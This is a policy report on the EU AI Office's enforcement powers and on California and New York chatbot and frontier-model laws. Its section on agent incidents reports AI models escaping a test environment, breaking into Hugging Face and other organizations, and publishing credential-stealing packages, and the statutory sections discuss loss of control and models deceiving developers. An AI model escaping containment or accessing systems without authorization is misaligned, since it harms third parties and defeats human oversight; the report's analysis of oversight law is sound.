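The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over models since 2 August 2026. The first, under *Article 91* of the AI Act, lets officials demand the documentation that the Act requires a provider to keep, plus any other information they need to check compliance. They must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline. The Scientific Panel can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its own work.

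The second is the power to test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the company's answers are not enough to judge compliance or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can do the testing itself or appoint independent experts.

The European Commission set out the details of this testing power in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Officials can ask for access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to everything that the company's own employees can use. They can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what they tested. Without this power, a company could see the test questions and train its model to pass them. When appointing outside experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with the provider in the previous 12 months.

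After testing a model, the Commission can use Article 93 of the AI Act to ask the provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can instead offer commitments during talks with the Office, and the Commission can make these binding.

Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) notes that the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing to provide information. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

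In urgent cases, the Commission can impose interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if it has made an initial finding that the company has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety.

The AI Office can ask a developer directly whether its model helps with cyberattacks and then test the model to check the answer. Officials had no such power in earlier European chatbot cases. Italy's data protection authority could ask OpenAI only about personal data, and officials enforcing the Digital Services Act must tie their questions to a platform's risks.

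### How the Office took charge of chatbots

The Commission proposed the 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. Most of it simplifies the AI Act and delays the Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or education, until December 2027 or August 2028. Parliament passed it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

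The amendment also rewrote Article 75, which divides the supervision of AI systems. The Office had shared in supervising systems built on general-purpose models from the start. Now it has sole charge of two groups:

- systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from another company in the same corporate group;
- AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine under the DSA, or that are themselves such a service.

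The Council, where the member states' governments sit, added the words about corporate groups to the Commission's proposal, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They stop a company from avoiding the Office's oversight by putting its model and its chatbot in separate subsidiaries. National authorities remain responsible for some of the first group of systems, including those for critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts.

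| Product | Who supervises the product | Who supervises the model |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | AI Office | AI Office |
| A chatbot that is part of a designated platform | AI Office | AI Office |
| A small companion app running on another company's general-purpose model | National authority | AI Office |
| A chatbot that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor | AI Office |

ChatGPT falls under the Office because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model behind it, and because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026. For products like this, one office can examine a harmful conversation, the model that produced it and the product's settings.

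The amendment gave the Office new powers over the systems it supervises. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff, and seal rooms during an inspection. It can also order a company to keep documents and explain how a system works. A company that resists can face daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover. Articles 91 to 93, which govern models, do not give European Commission officials the right to enter premises or impose daily penalties.

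Supervising chatbots could help the Office oversee frontier models. Inspectors examining how ChatGPT handles vulnerable users might find records showing what OpenAI knew about its model. Article 75a lets the Office use such information only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the Act also sets the duties on models, so the Office could probably use the information to enforce them. However, the inspection would have to concern the chatbot, and the most important records on frontier models are probably outside the EU.

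The rules for evidence gathered under the DSA are stricter. According to the amendment's preamble, officials may use information from one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. So if the DSA team learned of a serious problem with GPT models from OpenAI's risk assessment, it could not share the assessment for an AI Act case without OpenAI's consent. The DSA team may ask the AI Office for an opinion on the assessment, and the two teams must coordinate and take account of each other's fines. EU lawmakers also made the DSA assessment the first step in examining AI on very large platforms, but the Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act.

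Lawmakers justified the change by citing the reach of the largest platforms and the need for coherent supervision. The Office already had sole authority over the models, so it made sense to give it authority over the products built on them too. This argument does not depend on any European authority having investigated a chatbot.

### The first requests

On 24 August 2026 the Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, asking them for documents. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler says the Office had been very cooperative before August, but now expects companies to have their documents ready.

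Each request was titled "Simple request for information," which could mislead a company's lawyers. A company does not have to answer a simple request under the amended rules for AI systems, although any answer must be accurate. A model provider must answer a request made under Article 91.

On 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 published summaries of training data and estimated that about 20 more models should have had one but did not. Anyone can check for a summary without access to the model, so the missing ones are an easy first target for enforcement. But this check shows little about whether the Office can judge a company's tests for dangerous capabilities.

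The Office also opened three channels for outside information in August. One takes complaints about AI systems the Office supervises, another lets people who work with AI companies report violations securely, and the third is for companies that build on someone else's model. The Office therefore now receives both complaints about chatbots and tips about frontier models.

### The agent incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the test environment of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In a separate incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Frontier oversight is meant to prevent failures like these, neither of which involved companionship.

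OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did not name the companies when she spoke in Dublin that month, but said the Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether companies test models in environments the models cannot break out of.

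The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* records that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October. Its members discussed loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents. Under Article 2, the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, and it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Companies can argue that this exclusion covers a model that escapes during an internal test, because the model is still being tested. OpenAI said the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was not intended for public release.

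The exception for testing in real-world conditions is hard to apply to an agent that has escaped onto another company's servers. Although the agent is outside the laboratory, the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose.

LawAI makes a better case for the Office. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that once a model on the market is involved, the duty to report covers every model that played a significant part, because a report that left out the main cause would be of little use. The Act also requires providers of the most capable models to run adversarial tests, so it would be odd if the Act did not cover those tests at all. Some lawyers go further and argue that the duties bind a company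 throughout development if it intends to sell the model in the EU, although officials cannot enforce them until release.

This argument depends on a coincidence of timing. If the next escape involves only models that a company never intends to sell, the Office will have a much weaker claim. China's filing system has a similar gap, since it covers services offered to the public. The EU's powers over a model go much further, but they too may apply only once a company brings a product to market.

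### Two duties to report serious incidents

The AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents, one for AI systems and one for models.

| | Article 73 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Who receives the report | The national authority, or the AI Office for systems in its charge | The AI Office |
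| Deadline | At most 15 days, and less for deaths or serious disruption of infrastructure | "Without undue delay" |
| When it applies | In practice from December 2027, when the first high-risk rules start | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

The amendment changed Article 73 so that companies under the Office's supervision report to the Office, which passes the information to the national authority. The Office may therefore receive both kinds of report once the high-risk rules start. But few companion chatbots will lead to Article 73 reports, because the Act doesn't generally class them as high-risk.

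Both duties depend on a definition of "serious incident" that lawmakers wrote for AI systems. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers reused this definition unchanged when they added the section on models.

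A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot could count as a serious incident, since the definition includes deaths to which a system contributed indirectly. If the chatbot ran on a model with systemic risk, the model's provider might have to report the death under Article 55, even if the chatbot's provider did not have to under Article 73. Yet the break-in at Hugging Face barely fits the definition. LawAI notes that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, that there is no public evidence of a serious breach of fundamental rights, and that "property" seems to mean physical objects. Stolen data or a compromised server may not count.

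The Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines on general-purpose models, which treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. Their examples include cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. The Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, asks them to report serious cybersecurity breaches to which their model contributed. LawAI finds this broader reading persuasive because the purpose of reporting is to inform the Office about systemic risks. But neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, so a company could follow the narrower definition and defend that choice.

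OpenAI's reporting has been uneven. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the Office. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. That is plausible, but companies also have reasons to prefer a narrow definition of what must be reported.

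LawAI wants the Office to state that a model can be the attacker as well as the target, and that companies must report near misses that show a material rise in systemic risk. It also wants companies to report incidents involving weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Office could do much of this in new guidelines, though only lawmakers or the EU's courts could settle these points definitively. Another proposal would give people who report incidents some protection from punishment, as aviation does. The Code of Practice already states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

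More reports to the Office could also help other countries. The AI Act lets the Office share some information with US authorities, and US state laws also have reporting gaps.

### Staff for two jobs

Most of the 40 or so people in the Office's AI safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament. She was answering a question that followed the news about Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the work, and Anthropic has offered it access to Mythos. In July the Office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and control of AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser.

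Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement it faces. Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the current safety unit, although the two figures may not count the same kinds of work.

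The critics were concerned only with models, but the Office now supervises chatbots and platform AI as well. The amendment requires the Office to have adequate resources, and its preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. However, the EU's annual budget determines the actual sum, and any fines go to the general budget. The Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but it has no regular fee like the one that pays for DSA supervision.

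Chatbot work could also crowd out frontier work. When a national authority asks the Office to act on a system the Office supervises, it has four months to say whether it will. Anyone can also file a complaint about those systems. The AI Act sets no such deadline for evaluating a frontier model.

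## California and New York: a chatbot law and a frontier law in each state

California and New York each adopted a companion chatbot law and a frontier model law in 2025, which makes them the simplest American test of whether regulatory capacity carries over from one to the other. Neither state gave both jobs to one agency, although in each the same legislature and governor produced both laws within months and could easily have done so. The EU later gave both jobs to its AI Office. California came closer to this in 2026, when it passed a second chatbot law and set up a register of AI auditors.

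### Two California laws, two weeks apart

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 and SB 243, the companion chatbot law, on 13 October. Both took effect on 1 January 2026.

| | SB 243 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations |
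| Who has duties | Anyone who makes such a chatbot available in California | Developers of these models, with the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Keep a protocol for suicidal users, disclose that the chatbot is AI, protect known minors | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| Who receives reports | Office of Suicide Prevention | Office of Emergency Services |
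| Deadline | Once a year, from 1 July 2027 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Can the public see the reports? | Yes, the office posts the data online | No, they are exempt from the public records law |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| Who may sue | Anyone injured by a violation | The attorney general |

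The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines the chatbots it covers by what they can do, whatever their makers intended. The definition excludes customer-service bots, video game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants. It probably includes ChatGPT, and lawmakers meant it to. Trade groups led by TechNet had argued that the bill should not cover general-purpose chatbots. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in its analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), that people form intense attachments to these products too, and cited a user who had asked ChatGPT to play an inattentive partner and came to love it.

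SB 53 addresses much larger harms. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or crime, or a model that evades its developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the framework must cover outside assessments, the security of unreleased model weights and the company's response to incidents, and the company must review it every year.

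The law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, which are roughly of four kinds: tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The report can be short. According to the legal database Counsel Stack, it gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved a model the company was using internally.

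California's *SB 53* also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state can therefore learn something about a model that nobody outside the company has used. China's filing system doesn't provide this information because it begins when a company serves the public, and the EU's powers may not cover such models either.

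OpenAI is probably subject to both laws. From July 2027 it will tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often ChatGPT referred users to a crisis line, and it must tell another state office if it loses control of a model and someone is hurt. Neither law gives the receiving office the power to test the model or inspect the company's records. State officials may share SB 53 reports with other appropriate agencies, the legislature and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Office of Suicide Prevention could therefore receive these reports, but it seems unlikely to need them.

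### What SB 243 lost on the way

The version of SB 243 that the Assembly committee considered in July 2025 would have given the state much more information. It would have required companies to undergo regular independent third-party audits, publish a summary of the results, and report how often they detected suicidal thoughts among users and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. Companies would also have had to take reasonable steps against techniques that keep people talking, such as rewards at unpredictable intervals, and remind every user every three hours that the chatbot was not human.

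The final law dropped the audits and the rule on rewards, and it limited the three-hour reminder to users the company knows are minors. Companies must report how many crisis referrals they issued and describe their protocols, instead of reporting how often users expressed suicidal thoughts.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of danger because a company whose software misses most suicidal messages will issue few referrals, just like a company whose users are doing well. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, but it doesn't give the Office of Suicide Prevention a way to check them. Lawmakers dropped the other number, how often a chatbot brings up suicide unprompted. It would have been more useful for frontier oversight because it describes how the system behaves, and frontier evaluators look for that kind of evidence.

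TechNet's coalition had objected that audits and annual reports would impose significant costs on general-purpose models and do little for users. The committee answered that developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already detect suicidal messages, so they probably count them too. It added that audits stop companies from "grading their own homework."

The coalition also opposed letting individuals sue. It preferred the attorney general as the only enforcer, because companies could then ask a regulator for guidance and learn from its cases. Lawmakers kept the private lawsuits and gave the attorney general no role. The coalition was trying to limit its members' liability, but its proposal would have done more for state capacity, because state lawyers would have had to learn how companion chatbots work. Under SB 243, mostly plaintiffs' lawyers gain that knowledge. The law also requires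 the Office of Suicide Prevention to run a new database but appropriates no money for it.

### The vetoed bill and the ballot measure

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, wrote AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act. The first draft proposed safety audits, which Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media compared to crash-testing a car seat, and a standards board that would write rules for AI products that children use. The board would have been part of the Government Operations Agency, which runs much of the state's administration. Of the chatbot bills California considered that year, only this one would have created something like an AI regulator, with the power to write rules and a reason to hire people who understood the products.

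By the time the legislature passed AB 1064, the bill mainly restricted offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. Newsom vetoed it the same day he signed SB 243, and Pluribus News' *Newsom vetoes bill restricting youth access to AI chatbots* called the two decisions a split verdict.

In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media jointly backed a ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), that would have rewritten SB 243's chapter of the law. It would have restored independent audits, with the reports going to the state, and given enforcement to the attorney general. It also would have required companies to publish their child safety policies and let parents receive a notice if a child expressed an intent to self-harm.

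Business groups disliked the use of ballot initiatives. California's legislature generally cannot amend a law that voters have passed unless the measure allows it, so an initiative can fix the rules for years. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), an April letter to senators, described the initiative proposals as having happened "over the interim" and praised the new bill for bringing the debate back to the legislature. The Chamber still opposed the bill unless the Senate amended it.

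### Adam's Law

Steve Padilla, the senator who wrote SB 243, also wrote this bill, SB 1119. The Senate passed it 39 to 0, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after getting advice from ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the bill.

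From 1 July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new companion chatbot or substantially modifies an existing one. According to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the company must summarize how it evaluated each kind of harm, cite the public benchmarks it consulted, describe any tests of its own and, if it used only public benchmarks, explain why. A frontier evaluator would ask for much the same information about a test of cyberattack skills. The law lets a company reuse an assessment it did for another law if the two are substantially similar in scope and effect. An SB 53 assessment of catastrophic risk would almost certainly fail that condition because it covers very different harms.

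Companies must also undergo a child safety audit by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. They need an additional audit before releasing any modification that they have assessed as riskier for children. Auditors get the documents they need, though a company can require them to read the documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. They review the company's controls and the tests it ran, but the law does not give them a right to test the chatbot themselves.

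Companies must send the attorney general a summary of each audit within 30 business days. The attorney general's office can obtain the full report "for cause," with trade secrets and private details redacted. By 2028 the office must also open a channel for consumers to complain about companion chatbots.

Penalties can reach $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. An intentional violation affecting 1,000 children could bring a $15 million penalty, far more than SB 53 allows for a single violation by a frontier developer. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can also sue.

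Adam's Law does more for state capacity than SB 243 did, but an earlier draft would have done more. CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) summarizes successive versions of the bill. At first, auditors would have sent every full report to the attorney general, who would have published an annual report on them starting in 2028. Later amendments replaced the automatic delivery of full reports with summaries and removed the annual report. The April version had also required the attorney general to adopt regulations. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) expected significant one-time costs for the regulations and major annual costs for the report. Much of that money would have paid for people to read chatbot audits and write rules about chatbots, so cutting the work to save money also removed the reason to hire them. The final law, like SB 243, has no appropriation. Penalties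 the attorney general wins go into a law enforcement fund, but only after a successful case.

The final law also does not require companies to tell the state when something goes wrong. A California Senate press release promised an incident reporting mechanism overseen by the attorney general, but the law created a form for consumers and a separate channel through which outsiders report incidents to the company. If a company learns that a child has died because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent, where practicable, and keep the conversations for at least three years, but it does not have to tell any public official. SB 53 would rarely fill this gap, because a suicide after a long conversation with a chatbot would be hard to describe as a loss of control of the model or a catastrophe. China removed a similar reporting duty from its companion rules before they took effect.

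### Who the audits will reach

Until 2032, companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits. SB 53 uses the same figure to define large frontier developers. The chatbot law's drafters may have borrowed the figure from SB 53 or simply chosen a round number that spares start-ups. Character.AI and Replika are probably exempt, while OpenAI, Google and Meta are not. California's chatbot audits will therefore start with companies that also build frontier models. That is better for carry-over to frontier oversight than the situation in China, where the leading developers left the assessment system by removing their companion characters.

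California's large developers can also avoid child safety audits, because most of Adam's Law, apart from its rules on checking ages, applies only to operators that allow children to use their chatbots. Anthropic, which does not allow under-18s to use Claude, would not need an audit. OpenAI is unlikely to give up its teenage users, but any company that found the audits intrusive could do so.

### One register for all AI auditors

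In California, the strongest candidate for carrying capacity over from chatbot regulation to frontier oversight is AB 1405, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. It requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the definition, which covers any audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. That includes child safety audits and would include an audit of whether a frontier developer was following the safety framework that SB 53 requires.

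Registered auditors must be independent of the companies they audit and cannot audit their own work. They must keep their evidence for ten years and state in each report what they could not assess. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

The chatbot law depends directly on this register. Padilla's bill contained two versions of its audit section, one to apply if AB 1405 became law and one if it did not. The second version includes rules on auditors' independence and competence. The first, which now applies, omits them because AB 1405 supplies them.

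Companies must finish their first child safety audits by 1 January 2029, the day auditor registration becomes compulsory. Unless the agency opens the register early, unregistered auditors could do most of the first round without being bound by AB 1405's standards.

A related measure, SB 813, lets the Government Operations Agency designate more specialized bodies called independent verification organizations, the kind of private testers that Fathom wants for companion chatbots. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the state must by January 2028 certify organizations able to test frontier models. The same article reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, to investigate the Hugging Face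 break-in. A child safety auditor reading policies on a company's premises would need far less computing.

Lawmakers briefly considered a more direct link between child safety and AI standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* analyzed a version of the bill in which a commission would have worked on AI standards. An e-Safety Advisory Commission would have taken that job if a separate bill on addictive social media created one. Newsom signed the social media bill, so under that version, a body set up to protect children online would have advised on standards for AI in general. But the definitions in GovBuddy's *SB 813* no longer mention a commission, and McNerney's office refers to working groups instead.

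The register could also give the state a steady source of money for AI work, which none of the chatbot laws provides. Auditors will pay annual fees, up to the reasonable cost of running the register. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The legislature still has to appropriate the fees before the agency can spend them. Officials who keep a list of auditors will also learn much less about AI than the auditors do.

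There are two reasons not to count the register as carry-over yet. First, SB 53 does not require audits, so a frontier developer will deal with a registered auditor only if it chooses to hire one to check its compliance or if lawmakers amend the law. Second, the register did not begin with the chatbot rules. Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 in 2025, before either SB 243 or SB 53 had passed, and the summary of the first version was mostly about automated systems that help make decisions about people, for instance in public agencies. Still, chatbot regulation has given the register its first big group of customers, so if California later requires frontier audits, the same companies will already have used it.

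The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both auditing bills because they would create California-specific rules while national and international standards were still developing. But OpenAI supported the bills and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A national law might preempt California's.

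### New York's pair

New York passed its AI companion law as part of the state budget in May 2025, and it took effect on 5 November. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's frontier law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite parts of it. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026.

| | Companion law | RAISE Act as amended |
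|---|---|---|
| In force | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| What it covers | AI designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship | Frontier models, with the main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Respond to signs of suicide or self-harm, and remind users at least every three hours that the companion is not human | Publish a safety framework, register with the state, report safety incidents |
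| Who receives reports | Nobody | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | None | 72 hours |
| Penalties | Up to $15,000 a day | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, and $1,000 a day for failing to file |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and the Department of Financial Services |

New York's companion law apparently covers only systems that do all three of these things: remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. ChatGPT may not qualify because it mostly waits for the user to speak, though California's definition would cover it more easily. The New York law may therefore bring the attorney general into contact with companion start-ups but not with OpenAI or Google.

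It also does not require companies to file anything, so the attorney general has to learn about violations from users, journalists or lawsuits. In November 2025, Hochul wrote to tell companion companies that the law had taken effect. Officials can send a letter like that without technical staff, and so far they have not needed any to run the law.

The RAISE Act gives New York much more oversight capacity. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reports that the March amendments added registration and new reporting duties and set up an office to handle them. The office can also write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This goes further than California's SB 53, which sends incident reports to an existing disaster agency. When companies find a gap in a definition, a rulemaking office can tighten it without waiting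 for the legislature.

The division of enforcement is a little unclear. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026), written before the amendments, described the attorney general as the enforcer and the new office as the overseer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) found that the amended act gives the department itself broad enforcement authority. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* lists penalties that are a tenth of those in the version the legislature first passed.

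Hochul complained that New York's original frontier bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." The amendments aligned it with California's frontier law, SB 53, and borrowed heavily from that law, including some of its key definitions. The two frontier laws therefore have more in common with each other than either has with its own state's chatbot law.

The office sits in the Department of Financial Services, which suggests a second source of capacity. The department regulates banks and insurers, and since 2017 it has required them to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. Frontier developers will have the same deadline, partly by coincidence, since RAISE already set 72 hours when its reports were meant for the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. But the department has run a rapid reporting system for years, knows how companies behave when they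 are unsure whether an incident counts, and normally charges the companies it supervises for the cost of supervision. Its staff could use all of this on frontier incidents. New York resembles other places where financial supervisors already had powers and a working incident channel when AI rules arrived. The companion law did not help build the department's powers or its reporting channel.

### What each pair shares

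| Question | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same public body handle both? | Separate offices receive the reports. The attorney general enforces SB 53 and will enforce Adam's Law, whose main duties start in July 2027 | The attorney general enforces both laws, but frontier filings go to the Department of Financial Services |
| Does it act under the same legal power? | No | No |
| Do the same people or budget do the work? | No shared team or money in either 2025 law; auditors' fees may later pay for a shared register | No shared team or money in the laws |
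| Do companies file the same form, or do officials apply the same concept? | Not in the 2025 laws. From 2029, "covered AI audit" applies to both | No |

The attorney general is the only official with a role under both the chatbot law and the frontier law in each state, but this is weak evidence of reuse. State attorneys general enforce many laws, so a frontier law would have gone to them whether or not a chatbot law existed. The overlap could still become useful in California. Once audit summaries arrive, the office that decides whether to sue OpenAI under SB 53 will also hold summaries of how OpenAI manages risks to children. A company that ignored its own child safety procedures might well be careless about its frontier framework, and the attorney general's lawyers could reasonably look there next. However, they can get the full audit only if they have cause under Adam's Law, and it would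 cover only child safety.

SB 243 and AB 1405 define artificial intelligence in the same words, but neither law is the source of the definition, which California had adopted before either bill.

There is little enforcement record so far, partly because key dates have not arrived. RAISE has not yet taken effect. SB 243's first reports are due in July 2027, and the first child safety audits are due by 2029. The Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing annual summaries of SB 53 incidents in 2027, so the public has no official count of reports yet. SB 243 relies on private lawsuits, so it will never produce an agency enforcement record.

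### The people who wrote the laws

The best objection to this mostly negative result is that capacity may have grown in the legislature rather than in agencies. In California the same few legislators worked on chatbots, auditing and frontier models, and they and their staff may have applied what they learned from one subject to the next.

Padilla wrote SB 243 and Adam's Law and chaired the Senate committee that heard AB 1405 (Senate Committee on Governmental Organization, *AB 1405*, 2025). Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1064 and AB 1405, co-wrote Adam's Law, and chaired the committee that analyzed SB 243 and SB 813. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, co-wrote AB 1405 with her (LegiPlex, *Assembly Bill 1405*). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Adam's Law, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), starts from SB 243 and then discusses AB 1064 as a complementary bill, so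 committee staff clearly built on earlier attempts.

Encode, a group that campaigns on AI safety, also worked on both subjects. It was a sponsor of the frontier bill, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53*, and the Legislature's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* lists it among the chatbot bill's supporters.

This kind of learning is visible in the laws. Audits were dropped from SB 243 in 2025, and lawmakers restored them in 2026 along with a way to vet the auditors. Committee staff analyzing SB 243 had to explain why training a chatbot to please users makes it flatter them, and a legislature that understands this is better prepared to ask sensible questions about frontier models. The audit law's exemption for smaller companies also suggests that its drafters looked to the frontier law, or at least had the same companies in mind.

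There is less evidence from New York. Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored RAISE, had earlier sponsored the state's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds, and Hochul's office helped negotiate both the companion law and the final RAISE Act. That suggests some shared experience, but the two AI laws have so little in common that it is hard to identify anything one contributed to the other.

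A legislature's knowledge is also a fragile form of state capacity. California's term limits remove legislators after 12 years, and their staff often leave with them. Legislators can require reports, but they cannot read them or question an engineer about them, and they must persuade their colleagues to fund the people who can. The California legislature approved the audits but dropped the attorney general's annual report on them.

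## Companion chatbot laws in other states and Utah's AI office

By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws, starting with California and New York. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted eleven in June, and Hawaii became the twelfth. Of the ten laws passed after California's and New York's, Hawaii's is already in force and the other nine take effect in 2027. Utah was not among the twelve states. It set up an AI office in 2024 and wrote most of its AI rules afterwards.

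### What the ten laws require

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), by three lawyers at the firm DLA Piper, compares all twelve laws and sorts their duties into four groups: telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to users in crisis, and not letting a chatbot pose as a licensed professional. None of the four involves an official testing a chatbot or inspecting a company.

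| State | Chatbots covered | What stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Any that simulate human conversation | Companies must estimate users' ages and report yearly to the attorney general |
| Connecticut | Any that simulate human conversation | Bars companies from offering minors a companion that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions |
| Georgia | Those that sustain a relationship | Companies must estimate ages where a chatbot's features may produce sexually explicit content |
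| Hawaii | Those that sustain a relationship | No exception for business chatbots; requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts |
| Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska | Any that simulate human conversation | Extra protection for minors |
| Oregon | Those that sustain a relationship | Companies must use clinical expertise to decide how to help users who stay suicidal after a referral |
| Rhode Island | Those that sustain a relationship | No extra duties for minors |
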